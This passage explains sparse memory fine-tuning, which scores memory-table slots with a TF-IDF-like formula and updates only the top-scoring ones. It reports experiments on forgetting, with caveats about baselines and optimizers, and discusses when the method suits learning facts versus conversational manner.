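score(i) = (uses of slot i on this batch / uses of all slots on this batch) × log( (|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1) )

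The method scores each slot in the table by multiplying its share of the new batch's uses by log(1,001 / (b + 1)), where b is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text use that slot. Suppose the new batch uses the table 1,000 times. A slot with 60 of those uses that also appears in all 1,000 web batches scores 0.06 × log(1) = 0. A slot with 40 uses that appears in only nine web batches scores 0.04 × log(100.1), or about 0.18. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time for single facts, and freezes everything else.

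In one experiment, a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another and was then tested on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Full fine-tuning lowered its F1 score by 89% and LoRA by 71%. Sparse memory fine-tuning lowered it by 11% and taught the model at least as many of the new facts. On a second task, learning from Wikipedia passages, full fine-tuning and LoRA matched the sparse method on the new questions but caused much more forgetting.

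The percentages make the losses look larger than they are. The ordinary model started with an F1 score of only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions, so an 89% fall is a loss of about 0.12. The researchers also trained the sparse method with plain gradient descent but the other methods with AdamW. When they used AdamW for all of them, the sparse method still forgot less. When they used plain gradient descent for all of them, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less than before but also learned less.

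The model in these experiments was pretrained with a memory table, which most downloadable chat models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to an existing pretrained model. Sparse updates again taught the model new facts with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught it little and severely damaged its maths ability.

This method is well suited to learning facts. Lin and colleagues found that a fact typically depends on 100 to 500 slots, and that changing as few as 25 could be enough to learn it. A support agent's manner affects nearly every word it says, so it may depend on the same slots as ordinary conversation, in which case the scoring rule would leave them frozen. A support assistant might learn a new product's error codes this way but still need another method to learn how to talk to customers.
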